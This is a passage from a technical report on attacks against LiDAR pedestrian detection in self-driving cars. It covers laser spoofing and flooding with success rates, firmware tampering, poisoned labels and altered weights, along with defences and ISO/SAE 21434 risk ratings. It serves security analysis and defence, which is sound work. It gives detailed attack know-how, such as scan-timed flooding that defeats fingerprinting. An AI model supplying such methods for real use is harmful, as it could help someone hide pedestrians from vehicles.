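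A test that needs less computation runs the detector once a second on a stored scan with known pedestrians. Each run takes 18.3 milliseconds, so the test uses less than 2 per cent of the Jetson Orin's time. It would probably catch a bit flip that ruins pedestrian detection in general, but it would miss a one-bit backdoor unless the stored scan contained something like the trigger.

Engineers can also limit each layer's output to the range they observed during calibration. This would contain the effect of a weight that jumped to 3.4 × 10³⁷, but it would do little against the one-bit backdoor above, which only changes a weight from −0.1 to −1.6.

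When a check fails, the computer can reload the weights from the signed file. During the reload, the car has to slow down or rely on its other sensors. Reloading repairs flipped bits in memory, but an attacker who still has access can flip them again. If the check keeps failing, the car should stay off the road until someone has examined the computer.

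## Attackers who control the sensor or what it sees

An attacker with no access to the training data, the model or the onboard computer can still manipulate the scan by shining laser light into the sensor, placing an object in front of it, disturbing its electronics or altering its software. The detector may then miss a pedestrian on a crossing even though it is working as designed, and reloading clean weights would not fix the problem.

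### False echoes

A LiDAR accepts any light of the right wavelength that arrives while it is waiting for an echo. If the nearest real surface is 30 metres away, but a stronger pulse from an attacker arrives 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 10 metres away instead. The attacker can move a point nearer or farther along its beam, but not sideways to another beam. The attacker must time the pulse precisely, because an error of one nanosecond shifts the point by 15 centimetres.

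In the first attack of this kind, in 2015, the attacker's device received the LiDAR's pulses and sent them back late, so the false points could never appear closer than the device. Later attackers synchronised their lasers with the sensor by using a photodiode to pick up its pulses and the known scan pattern to predict when it would measure in a given direction. This requires detailed knowledge of the sensor model but none of the object detector.

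Early synchronised attacks injected about 10 points. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) injected more than 6,000 into a Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-channel sensor from 2016, at a distance of 10 metres. Faking a realistic car just ahead takes about 2,000 points. An attacker with this equipment can therefore fake a whole car without searching for a small pattern that exploits a weakness in the detector. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres from scan to scan.

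### Random timing and paired pulses

Nearly all earlier experiments had used the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine LiDARs, including newer ones with two features that manufacturers added to prevent interference between neighbouring LiDARs. Timing randomization varies the interval between pulses. Pulse fingerprinting sends a recognisable pattern, such as two pulses separated by a set interval, and rejects echoes that do not match.

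On the Livox Horizon, the interval varies by up to 0.3 microseconds, which corresponds to 45 metres. An attacker who cannot predict the interval cannot choose where a false point appears. The table gives the number of points the group injected into seven sensors.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | Points injected | Could the attacker choose their positions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
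| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | Only in pairs at equal distances |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | At best for a random subset |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |

The OS1-32 also operates at 865 nanometres, while most of the LiDARs that Guesmi and Shafique list use 905. Its low count may therefore be partly due to the attacker's laser as well as to random timing.

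To estimate the effect on detection, the group added the measured errors to a simulated car in a KITTI scene. Without random timing, the false car fooled the detectors in at least 88 per cent of cases on average. Random timing reduced the average to 34 per cent or less for most models. Fingerprinting at the XT32's level lowered the success rate by only about 3 percentage points, because 100 correctly placed points were usually enough to fool the detectors. The test counted an attack as successful if a detected box overlapped the intended position even slightly, which favours the attacker.

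Random timing makes it hard for an attacker to create a false car, but it does not stop them from erasing a real person, because the false points can then land anywhere. The group's high-frequency removal attack floods the receiver with pulses, which the sensor records in place of the real echoes, so scattered points replace the object in the data. The attacker does not need to synchronise with the sensor or know its scan pattern. The group estimates that the attack could clear an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough for five cars.

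### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Until 2025, nobody had shown that a laser attack could follow a car at normal speed. The fastest earlier test against an approaching LiDAR ran at 5 km/h over 10 metres. *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues) describes one earlier setup that filled a car's roof and boot with about 20 kilograms of equipment.

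Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that automatically aims two attack lasers at a LiDAR (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, NDSS security conference, 2025). An infrared camera finds the LiDAR by its laser light, and a motor keeps the attack lasers pointed at it. An ordinary camera with image recognition lost the sensor at 10 metres, but the infrared camera could find one more than 100 metres away.

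The group tested the device on a closed road. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane, 10 metres from the device. A human driver approached at up to 60 km/h in a car with a LiDAR on its roof, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device. Against the Livox Horizon, the group flooded the receiver continuously.

Flooding alone removed at most 20 per cent of the points from the Hesai XT32 and AT128, which use fingerprinting. Faster pulses are more likely to match the fingerprint by chance, but they overheat the attacker's laser. The group therefore developed an adaptive version that fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the target, which lets the laser cool between scans. In stationary tests, this version removed 96 per cent of the points from the XT32 and all of them from the AT128.

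The table gives the results, as percentages, for the car moving at 60 km/h. The detector was Livox's own for the Horizon and a version of PointPillars for the AT128.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
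| 40–50 m | 89 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 30–40 m | 100 | 100 | 53 | 87 |
| 20–30 m | 100 | 96 | 49 | 50 |
| 10–20 m | 100 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 32 | 27 |

The Horizon result is serious because the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was about 20 metres away, which is roughly the distance a car needs to brake from 60 km/h. It hid her in every scan until the car was 30 metres away. At 60 km/h and 10 scans a second, the sensor delivers about six scans between 30 and 20 metres. If the outcome of each scan is independent, an attack that succeeds in 96 per cent of scans has a 78 per cent chance of hiding her in all six.

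The AT128 result is much weaker. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so an attack success rate of 50 per cent shows no effect. Below 10 metres, the detector missed her less often under attack than without one. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at close range mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, and they expect a better receiver to fix this. With the attack as tested, the car would probably have detected her at least once in time to brake, because at a success rate of 50 per cent the chance of missing her in six independent scans is under 2 per cent.

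The group also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that controlled its own brakes. At 5 km/h, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but hit the mock car when attacked. In another run, at 15 km/h, the attack made it stop for a wall that did not exist. However, the vehicle was slow, carried an older sensor, the VLP-32c, and detected objects by grouping neighbouring points rather than with a neural network. The fast car in the other test was not controlled by self-driving software, so neither test covered all the steps that determine whether a robotaxi at 60 km/h would hit a pedestrian.

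The device also needs a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height, because it aims only from side to side. The group calls the device costly. Still, the threat model for a passer-by with a laser should now include attacks at distances of 110 metres and at ordinary traffic speeds.

### What rain changes

Capraru and colleagues add weather to the threat model. Their attacker inserts or hides objects with synchronised laser pulses, from a roadside post or another car, and chooses a rainy day to do it. They model the strength of an echo from distance z as

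P(z) = (ρ / z²) × exp(−2αz), with α = 0.01 × R^0.6

where ρ is the reflectivity of the object and R the rainfall in millimetres an hour. In light rain of 2 millimetres an hour, an echo from 30 metres has about 40 per cent of its strength in dry air. In heavy rain of 30 millimetres, it has about 1 per cent.

A wet road also acts as a mirror, reflecting the laser away from the sensor. In measurements the group cites, heavy rain removed more than 90 per cent of the ground points beyond 12 metres. Real cars also return fewer points in these conditions, so an attacker needs fewer to fake one. Capraru and colleagues report that 10 to 20 well-placed points can make several detectors report a car with high confidence, whereas earlier attacks used 60 to 200.

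Rain weakens three common checks at the same time:

- A penetration check asks whether laser beams pass through an object. They do pass through a false car and hit the road behind it, which gives it away. On a wet road, few echoes come back from behind the car, so it appears solid.
- A shadow check looks for the empty area that a solid object leaves behind it. A wet road is full of empty areas.
- A consistency check compares successive scans. In rain, the number of points on a car 13 metres away varied between about 50 and 100, so a strict check raises false alarms and a lenient one lets false objects through.

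Rain also makes the attack harder because it weakens the LiDAR pulses that the attacker's device must detect. Capraru and colleagues point out that these pulses cross the rain only once before reaching the attacker. A single crossing should halve the exponent in their formula for the attacker, but the formula keeps the factor for two crossings, so they probably overstate how much rain limits the attacker's range.

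A larger doubt is whether an attacker could place 10 to 20 points exactly on a newer sensor. This requires synchronisation, and the attacks that Capraru and colleagues list targeted older rotating LiDARs such as the VLP-16. Random timing would scatter such a small pattern just as it scatters a large one. Flooding a newer sensor avoids this problem, and rain might help by weakening the real echoes that the attacker has to drown out, though this needs testing.

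### Objects, mirrors, shadows and tape

An attacker can also mislead a LiDAR without electronics, by using a carefully shaped object. The object adds real echoes to the scan, and the detector misreads the combination of the object and whatever stands next to it. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes an object on a car's roof that hid the whole car from the detector in 80 per cent of cases. The attacker does not need to aim or time a signal, and randomizing the LiDAR's pulses does not stop the attack because the echoes are genuine. However, the attacker needs the detector's weights or a good surrogate model to find the shape, and the object has to be in the right place when the self-driving car arrives.

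Other methods remove echoes. A mirror deflects the pulse, so the sensor receives either nothing or an echo from whatever the mirror reflects. If a mirror 10 metres ahead deflects the pulse to a wall another 5 metres away, the sensor places the wall 15 metres straight ahead, behind the mirror, and may not detect the mirror at all. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) criticises earlier work for not modelling how a mirror's angle, distance and size distort the point cloud. Without such a model, nobody can predict when the attack will work on a moving car.

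Dark or transparent materials can create an empty patch that resembles the shadow behind an object. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues adjusted the position and size of such patches to mislead detectors. In simulation, the attack succeeded every time at distances between 11 and 21 metres. It works because real objects have empty space behind them, so detectors unintentionally learn to treat empty space as a sign of an object. A defence that checks for plausible shadows could therefore be relying on a shadow the attacker created.

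Water mist and smoke reflect laser pulses back to the sensor. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* recorded both with a LiDAR, trained a generative network to imitate them, and found that adding the imitations around a car lowered detection rates. An attacker has little control over where a cloud drifts, but the cloud leaves no object behind for an investigator to find.

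*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes the perspective-shift attack, which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker changes the sensor's view by sticking a specific kind of tape over the LiDAR or the camera. This requires touching the car but not opening it, and both sensors are usually within reach when the car is parked. The tape stays on the car as it drives, whereas a roadside laser works only while the car is in range. An inspection before each trip should find the tape, and a robotaxi operator can make such inspections routine more easily than a private owner can.

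### Interference and false positions

A LiDAR contains circuits that pick up radio waves, although manufacturers test how well it resists accidental interference. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that deliberate electromagnetic interference can reach three parts of the sensor: the circuit that receives the laser light, the sensors that monitor the unit's condition, and the mechanism that steers the beam. A false signal in the receiver can look like an echo. If the monitoring sensors report a false fault, the unit may shut itself down. Interference with the steering mechanism can place points in the wrong directions. Pulse fingerprinting checks only light, so it offers no obvious protection against a voltage that arises behind the photodiode or elsewhere in the sensor.

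An attacker can distort a scan indirectly by sending false satellite positioning signals. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.39 metres during a 100-millisecond sweep, so the sensor records the first and last points from different places. The software corrects for this with an estimate of the car's own motion. If false signals make the car appear to travel at 40 km/h, the correction misplaces the points at the end of the sweep by 28 centimetres. Errors in the turning rate have a larger effect on distant objects. An error of ten degrees a second adds up to one degree over the sweep, which displaces an object 40 metres away by 70 centimetres, more than the width of a pedestrian's bounding box. The attack works only if the correction relies on satellite data, because wheel sensors and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation inside the car, receive no outside signal that an attacker could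 imitate by radio.

Laser attacks can also corrupt the car's estimate of its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching each scan against earlier scans or a map. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) disrupted this matching by injecting moving patterns of false points. The attack worked even in cities and indoors, where earlier attacks had failed because there were so many real features to match. A car that misjudges its position may look for the crossing in the wrong place, although its detector can still find the woman. The group's defence compares the matching result with the motion measured by the inertial sensors. They say it detects the attack accurately and limits the drift in estimated position, using sensors that most such vehicles already have.

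### A LiDAR with altered firmware

An attacker who controls the software inside the LiDAR doesn't need a laser or line of sight. In Hallyburton and Pajic's vehicle test, malware in the LiDAR erased a traffic barrel from the scans, and the vehicle drove into the barrel. Hallyburton and colleagues examined how much such an attacker needs to know.

The attacker's malware can read only the sensor's own data packets. A 32-beam Velodyne sends about 175 of them per sweep, so at 10 sweeps a second the malware has less than 0.6 milliseconds to process each one. That is enough time for simple changes, but not for a long search for the perfect pattern. The attacker does not know in advance where the sensor sits on the car or what is around it, but the malware can estimate the mounting height and orientation from the data.

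The car can check whether the packets are plausible. Hallyburton and colleagues define four conditions:

1. The sweep has no more points than the sensor can produce.
2. It has no fewer than a set minimum, because most pulses normally return.
3. The packets arrive at regular intervals. If y is the deviation from the expected interval and σ its usual spread, (y/σ)² must stay below a limit.
4. If the sensor reports two echoes per pulse, the second is farther away than the first.

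These checks catch crude tampering, such as dropping every tenth packet, but not malware that changes only the distances and leaves the number and timing of the points alone. To hide the woman 20 metres away, the malware could replace the distances of the points on her with the distance to the wall behind her.

In simulators and on recorded data, attacks on a camera alone had little effect on safety because the fusion software relied on the LiDAR for 3D positions. Because of this reliance, attacks on the LiDAR led to emergency braking and collisions even though the cameras worked.

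Whoever writes a sensor's firmware has this kind of access without breaking in, so these experiments are relevant to the 2026 US inquiry into Chinese-made LiDAR, led by Idaho National Laboratory, and to proposals to ban such sensors. The experiments show that altered firmware can hide an obstacle, but not that any manufacturer has shipped such firmware. Hallyburton and Pajic used a sensor from Ouster, a US company, and any supplier has the capability they demonstrated. The laser attacks are not evidence of sabotage either, because they exploit the way LiDAR measures distance and worked on both American and Chinese sensors. Suspicion of a particular supplier would need other evidence, such as hidden functions in the firmware or an undocumented way to activate them. A ban would remove one group of suppliers from the threat model, but the carmaker would still have to inspect the firmware of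 the rest.

### Scenes that slow the detector

An attacker can also try to make the detector finish too late. The usual target is the step that discards overlapping boxes. Gu and colleagues explain that the computation this step requires grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes. There are 4,950 pairs to compare with 100 candidates and about two million with 2,000. The attacker needs an input that produces many weak candidates, even if almost none survive. *SlowLiDAR* (2023) applied this idea to LiDAR detectors by making small changes to the point cloud.

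The effect of extra points depends on the detector's design. They do not slow down PointPillars' network, because its input has a fixed size, but they can displace real points from that input. If false points fill 24,000 pillars, twice the limit, a distant person who occupies only a few pillars may lose half of them. Detectors that skip empty voxels have more to compute when a scan is crowded.

As with sponge poisoning, the danger depends on how much spare processing time the computer has for each scan. An attack that adds 30 milliseconds to PointPillars would be harmless on a Jetson Orin if nothing else needed the time, but would make an Orin Nano late on every scan. Gu and colleagues warn that delays can also accumulate. The tracker has more objects to follow, and late scans can form a queue. The final boxes may still be correct, so the car has to time the detector as well as check its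 output.

Delivering an adversarial input is harder than computing one. An attacker who edits scan files can move any point by a few centimetres, but a roadside laser cannot place thousands of points that precisely on a LiDAR with random timing. Malware in the sensor could do so if it can compute the changes in the time available for each packet.

### Defences at the sensor

Manufacturers designed the random timing and fingerprints to prevent accidental interference, so they could make both stronger against deliberate attacks. More complex fingerprints need more pulses, but the total laser power has to stay safe for people's eyes. Doubling the pulses either doubles the power or requires weaker pulses, which shorten the range. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a LiDAR chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot.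 Its threat model assumes the attacker knows how the defence works but not which values come next, as with a good cipher. The chip does not protect against shaped objects, and a carmaker cannot add it to sensors already on the road.

Software can try to recover the echoes hidden by jamming pulses. Most LiDARs report only the echoes they detect in the received signal. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) uses a neural network to rebuild the point cloud from the whole signal. It argues against a widespread belief that processing the data afterwards cannot defeat jamming. The network would have to run on the same onboard computer as the detector.

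A car may not need to recover the missing points if it detects that they are missing. Flooding produces a conspicuous patch of random points, which Sato and colleagues expect a measure of disorder to detect easily. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the moving-vehicle study, also discusses detection. Suppose a car at 60 km/h is 70 metres from the woman when the flooding starts and needs three scans to detect it. The car travels 5 metres in that time and can stop within another 20, so it can stop before reaching her without ever detecting her. However, anyone with a suitable laser could then stop traffic. Slowing down at first, and stopping only if the patch persists, would make such disruption less dangerous to the cars behind.

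Fusion with other sensors helps if the software does not accept the LiDAR data unchecked. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, which allows what researchers at Duke University call the frustum attack. The attacker places false points in front of or behind a real car, inside the cone that the car occupies in the camera's view, so the data from the two sensors still appear consistent. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that a few points can shift the car's perceived position by several metres. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combined infrared light against the camera with spoofing against the LiDAR, so that data from both sensors supported the same error.

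Hallyburton and colleagues tested two improvements in simulators and on recorded data. One monitors how often the sensors disagree. The other estimates 3D positions from the camera independently and tracks objects separately for each sensor before combining the tracks. This exposes a car that has moved along the camera's line of sight. The table compares both methods with the protections inside the sensor. Its costs are estimated from the work each method involves.

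| Defence | Result | Cost on the onboard computer | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing | False cars succeed in 34% of cases or less for most detectors, against at least 88% without it | None | Flooding |
| Fingerprinting | Continuous flooding removes at most 20% of points from two Hesai sensors | None | Flooding timed to the scan, which removes 96 to 100% |
| Disagreement monitor | False-object attacks succeed in under 20% of cases | Small if the camera detector already runs | Attacks on which both sensors agree |
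| Separate tracks for camera and LiDAR | Dangerous incidents fall below 5% for all attacks tested | A second 3D detector and tracker | Coordinated attacks on both sensors |
| Penetration and shadow checks | Work in dry conditions; false cars of 10 to 20 points pass on wet roads | One pass through the points around each box | Sparse false objects in rain |

The results come from different attacks and tests, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. A computer as slow as the Orin Nano could not run a second 3D detector in the 17 milliseconds left after PointPillars runs.

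An authenticated link protects data on the cable between the LiDAR and the computer. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each packet, and the computer rejects packets whose tag is wrong. At 1,750 packets a second, this takes little computation for a modern chip. It prevents someone who splices a device into the cable from forging packets. It doesn't protect against a laser aimed at the sensor, because the sensor tags the false measurements too, or against altered firmware that can use the key. Hallyburton and colleagues describe such malware as sitting inside the usual cryptographic safeguards.

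Scenes that slow the software down call for the same early limit on candidate boxes as a sponge backdoor. With a limit of 500, the software compares at most about 125,000 pairs, and applying the limit takes almost no computation. But if the software keeps only the highest-scoring boxes, many false ones can displace a real pedestrian's box that scores slightly lower. A car that reaches the limit should therefore slow down as it would for a blocked sensor.

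## From threat model to requirement: risk ratings, standards and law

Checking labels twice, testing chips against voltage glitches and running a second detector all require money or computing time. A carmaker decides which threats justify these defenses through a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the industry's procedure for rating attacks and setting security goals. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, defines the procedure. Its current edition dates from 2021.

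### The steps of a TARA

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe how a TARA proceeds:

1. Engineers list each asset and the property to protect, such as the integrity of the detector's weights.
2. They describe a damage scenario and rate its impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
3. They write a threat scenario, which states how the asset could lose the property.
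4. They trace the attack paths, the sequences of steps that would lead to this loss.
5. They rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example uses the most feasible one.
6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. They avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. To reduce it, they set a security goal and derive requirements that a test can check.

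Safety engineers separately analyse hazards that arise without an attacker. *SaSeVAL* (2021), which used a draft of the standard, describes a cross-check between the safety and security analyses. The security team rates the safety impact of its damage scenarios, and the safety team considers cyberattacks as possible causes of its hazards.

The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open and offers three examples. The simplest considers only the attack vector and gives every attack that needs physical access the lowest rating. Another uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws, and multiplies four factors:

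E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V is the attack vector, C the attack complexity, P the privileges required and U the user involvement. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91, and any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou point out that a key shared by a whole fleet and sitting behind an open debug port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip. Neither method suits an onboard computer that an attacker can buy and take home.

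The remaining method, based on attack potential, adds up points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the system | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
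| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

A sum of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 5 for high feasibility, 4 for medium, 3 for low, and 2 for very low.

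### The missed pedestrian, rated twice

The damage scenario is the woman on the crossing whom the car does not detect. Its safety impact is severe, whichever attack causes it.

In the first threat scenario, an annotator at a labelling firm compromises the integrity of the training labels, planting the suitcase backdoor by deleting the boxes around people with a certain kind of suitcase. The release tests contain no suitcases.

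In the second case, the model weights stored in the car lose their integrity. A mechanic who has the car for a day uses a voltage glitch to bypass secure boot and installs weights that lower every pedestrian's detection score. The computer does not check the model file separately.

The ratings below are illustrative. A carmaker would have to justify each one with evidence about its own suppliers and hardware.

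| Factor | Annotator deletes labels | Mechanic alters weights, no published method | Mechanic alters weights, published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 6 months (17) | Up to 6 months (17) | Up to 1 week (1) |
| Expertise | Proficient (3) | Multiple experts (8) | Proficient (3) |
| Knowledge | Restricted (3) | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Opportunity | Moderate (4) | Moderate (4) | Moderate (4) |
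| Equipment | Standard (0) | Specialised (4) | Specialised (4) |
| **Sum** | 27 | 33 | 12 |
| **Feasibility** | Very low | Very low | High |
| **Risk value** | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The annotator needs months because he has to wait for suitable scans to reach him in his normal work. He has to know the firm's review procedure, which outsiders don't know, but the only equipment he needs is his labelling software. The first mechanic needs help from specialists in both hardware and neural networks. The knowledge they need counts as public because they can recover anything unpublished from a computer they have bought. Once somebody has published the method and a ready-made file of weights, the next mechanic needs only the equipment and some skill.

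The opportunity score depends on who the attacker is. Breier and Hou assign 0 points for an owner, 4 for a workshop, and 10 for a stranger who has to open the car unnoticed. With the published method, the owner's total would be 8 (high feasibility) and the stranger's 18 (medium feasibility). The analysis should include the owner, even though the car is his own, because the attack could harm another road user, the woman on the crossing.

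The security goals and requirements could then look like this. The thresholds are also illustrative.

| | Poisoned labels | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security goal | No single person can make the detector overlook visible pedestrians by changing labels | The car drives itself only with weights that the manufacturer has released |
| Requirements | A second person approves every deleted pedestrian box. No everyday object lowers the compiled model's detection rate for pedestrians by more than 10 percentage points. | The computer checks the model file's signature and version at every start, and the weights in memory while driving. A glitch succeeds no more than once a week on average. |
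| Tests | Delete 300 pedestrian boxes and count how many the reviewers catch. Run 200 scans with each of 50 objects and 200 without. | Install an old file, an unsigned file and a file with one flipped bit. Attack production computers with voltage glitches. |

If the reviewers catch all 300 deletions, the carmaker can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 deletions of that kind. In the test with objects, if a detector normally finds 95 per cent of pedestrians, its detection rate would differ by about 2 percentage points between two sets of 200 scans by chance. A drop of 10 points would be hard to explain by chance if the scans come from different scenes.

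The glitching requirement takes longer to verify. Kühnapfel and colleagues succeeded against Tesla's computer in about one of 206 attempts. If a laboratory attacks a new computer for half an hour and all 60,000 attempts fail, it can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 in 20,000. But at 33 attempts a second, an attacker with that success rate would need only ten minutes on average. To show that the average time to a successful attack exceeds a given length, the test has to run about three times that long without a success, which means three weeks for the requirement above. Even then, the result applies only to the glitch settings that the laboratory tried.

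### After the first published attack

The illustrative risk from altered weights rises from 2 to 5 although nothing in the car has changed. Breier and Hou found the same effect when they rated four hardware attacks on chips without specific countermeasures. They based their ratings on published attacks.

| Hardware step | First attacker, own unit | Follower, own unit | Follower, workshop | Follower, stranger |
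|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4 (high) | 3 (high) | 7 (high) | 13 (high) |
| Voltage glitch on an access or start-up check | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 12 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Power analysis of an unprotected cipher | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 12 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Electromagnetic fault on a start-up or update check | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) | 15 (medium) | 21 (low) |

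The electromagnetic fault receives all four ratings, depending on who attacks and when. Much of this variation comes from the scale, because going from one month to six months adds 13 points, more than the combined width of the medium and low bands.

Breier and Hou propose rating, from the start, every hardware step of an attack by the effort it would take someone repeating the attack. Cars stay in service for well over a decade, which gives others time to learn from the first attacker. Smart card evaluators already rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

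They also propose giving a chip no credit for resisting an attack until evidence supports it. The evidence required depends on the attack's impact and reach. An attack with negligible impact needs only a written argument. If the impact is major or severe and the attack defeats secure boot or exposes a secret that many cars share, the supplier has to provide results from tests on production hardware, not just a description of the countermeasures. Under this rule, the start-up check that protects a pedestrian detector would always need such a test.

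Such tests are expensive. An attacker who finds an open debug port doesn't need a sophisticated power measurement, so engineers should close the port before they pay for the tests. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. In seven, the attacker used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function. Only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation.

An easier attack justifies ignoring a harder one only if it can do at least as much damage. Because an attacker could tamper with a car's brakes instead, analysts can reasonably ignore some attacks on a single detector, but not attacks that spread to a fleet.

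If engineers follow the proposal and rate every untested chip as though the attack were already public, many attack paths will reach the top of the scale, and the ratings will no longer help them decide what to test first. Breier and Hou applied their method to a reference design and to past attacks, which does not show how it would work in a carmaker's daily practice. A planned specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, would complement the method by letting a carmaker set a target, such as "low or below", for the attack feasibility that remains after all controls.

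### Poisoning and success rates

A TARA usually begins with an "item", a system that performs a function in the car. The annotator may have deleted his labels years before engineers defined that item, and several car models may use detectors trained on the same dataset. His window of opportunity has closed by the time anyone rates it, and access controls added afterwards cannot restore the deleted labels. Carmakers could run a separate TARA on the data collection, with the dataset as the item, and repeat it whenever a new supplier joins. Each car project would then inherit the findings.

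The points for elapsed time are also a poor fit. If the annotator needs four weeks instead of five, the sum falls from 27 to 14 and the risk rises from 2 to 4. Nobody can estimate the annotator's time to within a week, because none of the published LiDAR attacks used a dataset as large as a carmaker's.

The scale also has no factor for success rate. It treats an attack path as either existing or not, so it can't represent an attack that hides a pedestrian in 70 per cent of scans. Breier and Hou count repeated attempts as elapsed time, which works for an attacker who can glitch a chip for hours, but not for one with a roadside laser who gets a single chance as a car passes. Engineers can partly deal with this by writing the rate into the threat scenario, as in "The attack hides a pedestrian in every scan between 30 and 20 metres". A test can measure this, and it connects the rate to the collision.

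ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, add a related quantity, the chance that the car notices the attack. Their attacker sits on the network between a lane-position sensor and the steering software. He records normal traffic, fits a statistical model that predicts the next reading, and then sends the prediction with a small, slowly growing error. The steering software corrects for the false reading and moves the car out of its lane.

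In simulation, the car strayed 1.25 metres from its course, beyond the 0.9-metre limit, and spent 9.2 seconds outside the lane. Seven monitors each raised an alarm at most 2.4 per cent of the time during the attack, compared with 66 to 100 per cent for cruder attacks. Yet the standard calculation gave this attack and four cruder ones the same maximum risk value. For this reason, ud din and Ahmed include the measured detection rate when they calculate risk.

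They also compared their attacker with one who knows the car's design. The attacker without this knowledge scored 13 points lower, which raised the feasibility rating from low to high. Moving knowledge from "confidential" to "public" accounts for only 7 of those points on the standard's example scale, so the remaining 6 must come from other factors.

The experiment simulated a 380-kilogram vehicle at 20 km/h, with three runs per result and no LiDAR. A similar factor for LiDAR attacks would distinguish a laser that hides a pedestrian continuously from one that works half the time. The factor could also mislead, because a measured rate applies only to the attack tested. The violation rate for Wang and colleagues' stop-sign attacks rose from zero to about 70 per cent once the attacks were designed to account for the tracker. A carmaker that lowered a risk value because a weak attack had failed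 would be rewarding poor testing.

Breier and Hou cite a proposal by Schröder and Breier to rate attacks on machine-learning models in automated driving with separate indicators for the damage and the attacker's effort. Schröder and Breier concluded that no single value can express the effort. The LiDAR evidence is consistent with this, since one attacker needs millions of recordings and another needs a few minutes in the labelling software. A carmaker still has to make a decision based on these indicators.

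Other researchers use machine learning to carry out the TARA itself. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) introduces DefenseWeaver, which uses language models to draw attack trees and rate risks. Its developers report that it drew better attack trees than human experts in six scenarios. Faster analysis would make it easier to repeat a TARA after every retraining, but it would not fix the problems with the risk-rating scale.

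### Failures without an attacker

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two international standards that cover failures a TARA leaves out. It concerns cars that behave dangerously although nothing is broken, for example because rain hides a pedestrian from the LiDAR. Engineers search for such situations and test until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it would cover a detector that misses people with wheelbarrows because annotators accidentally left them unlabeled, but not if an annotator was bribed to do so.

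ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification" (an early form of standard) from 2024, applies to safety-related AI in road vehicles. It calls for manufacturers to set safety requirements for the AI system, manage datasets throughout their life, and build a documented argument that the system is safe enough. It covers training data far more directly than the security standards do, and the records it calls for would help trace a poisoned label. But it addresses errors rather than deliberate attacks, and leaves the analysis of attackers to ISO/SAE 21434. Neither document binds a carmaker unless a law or contract refers to it.

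### The UN regulations

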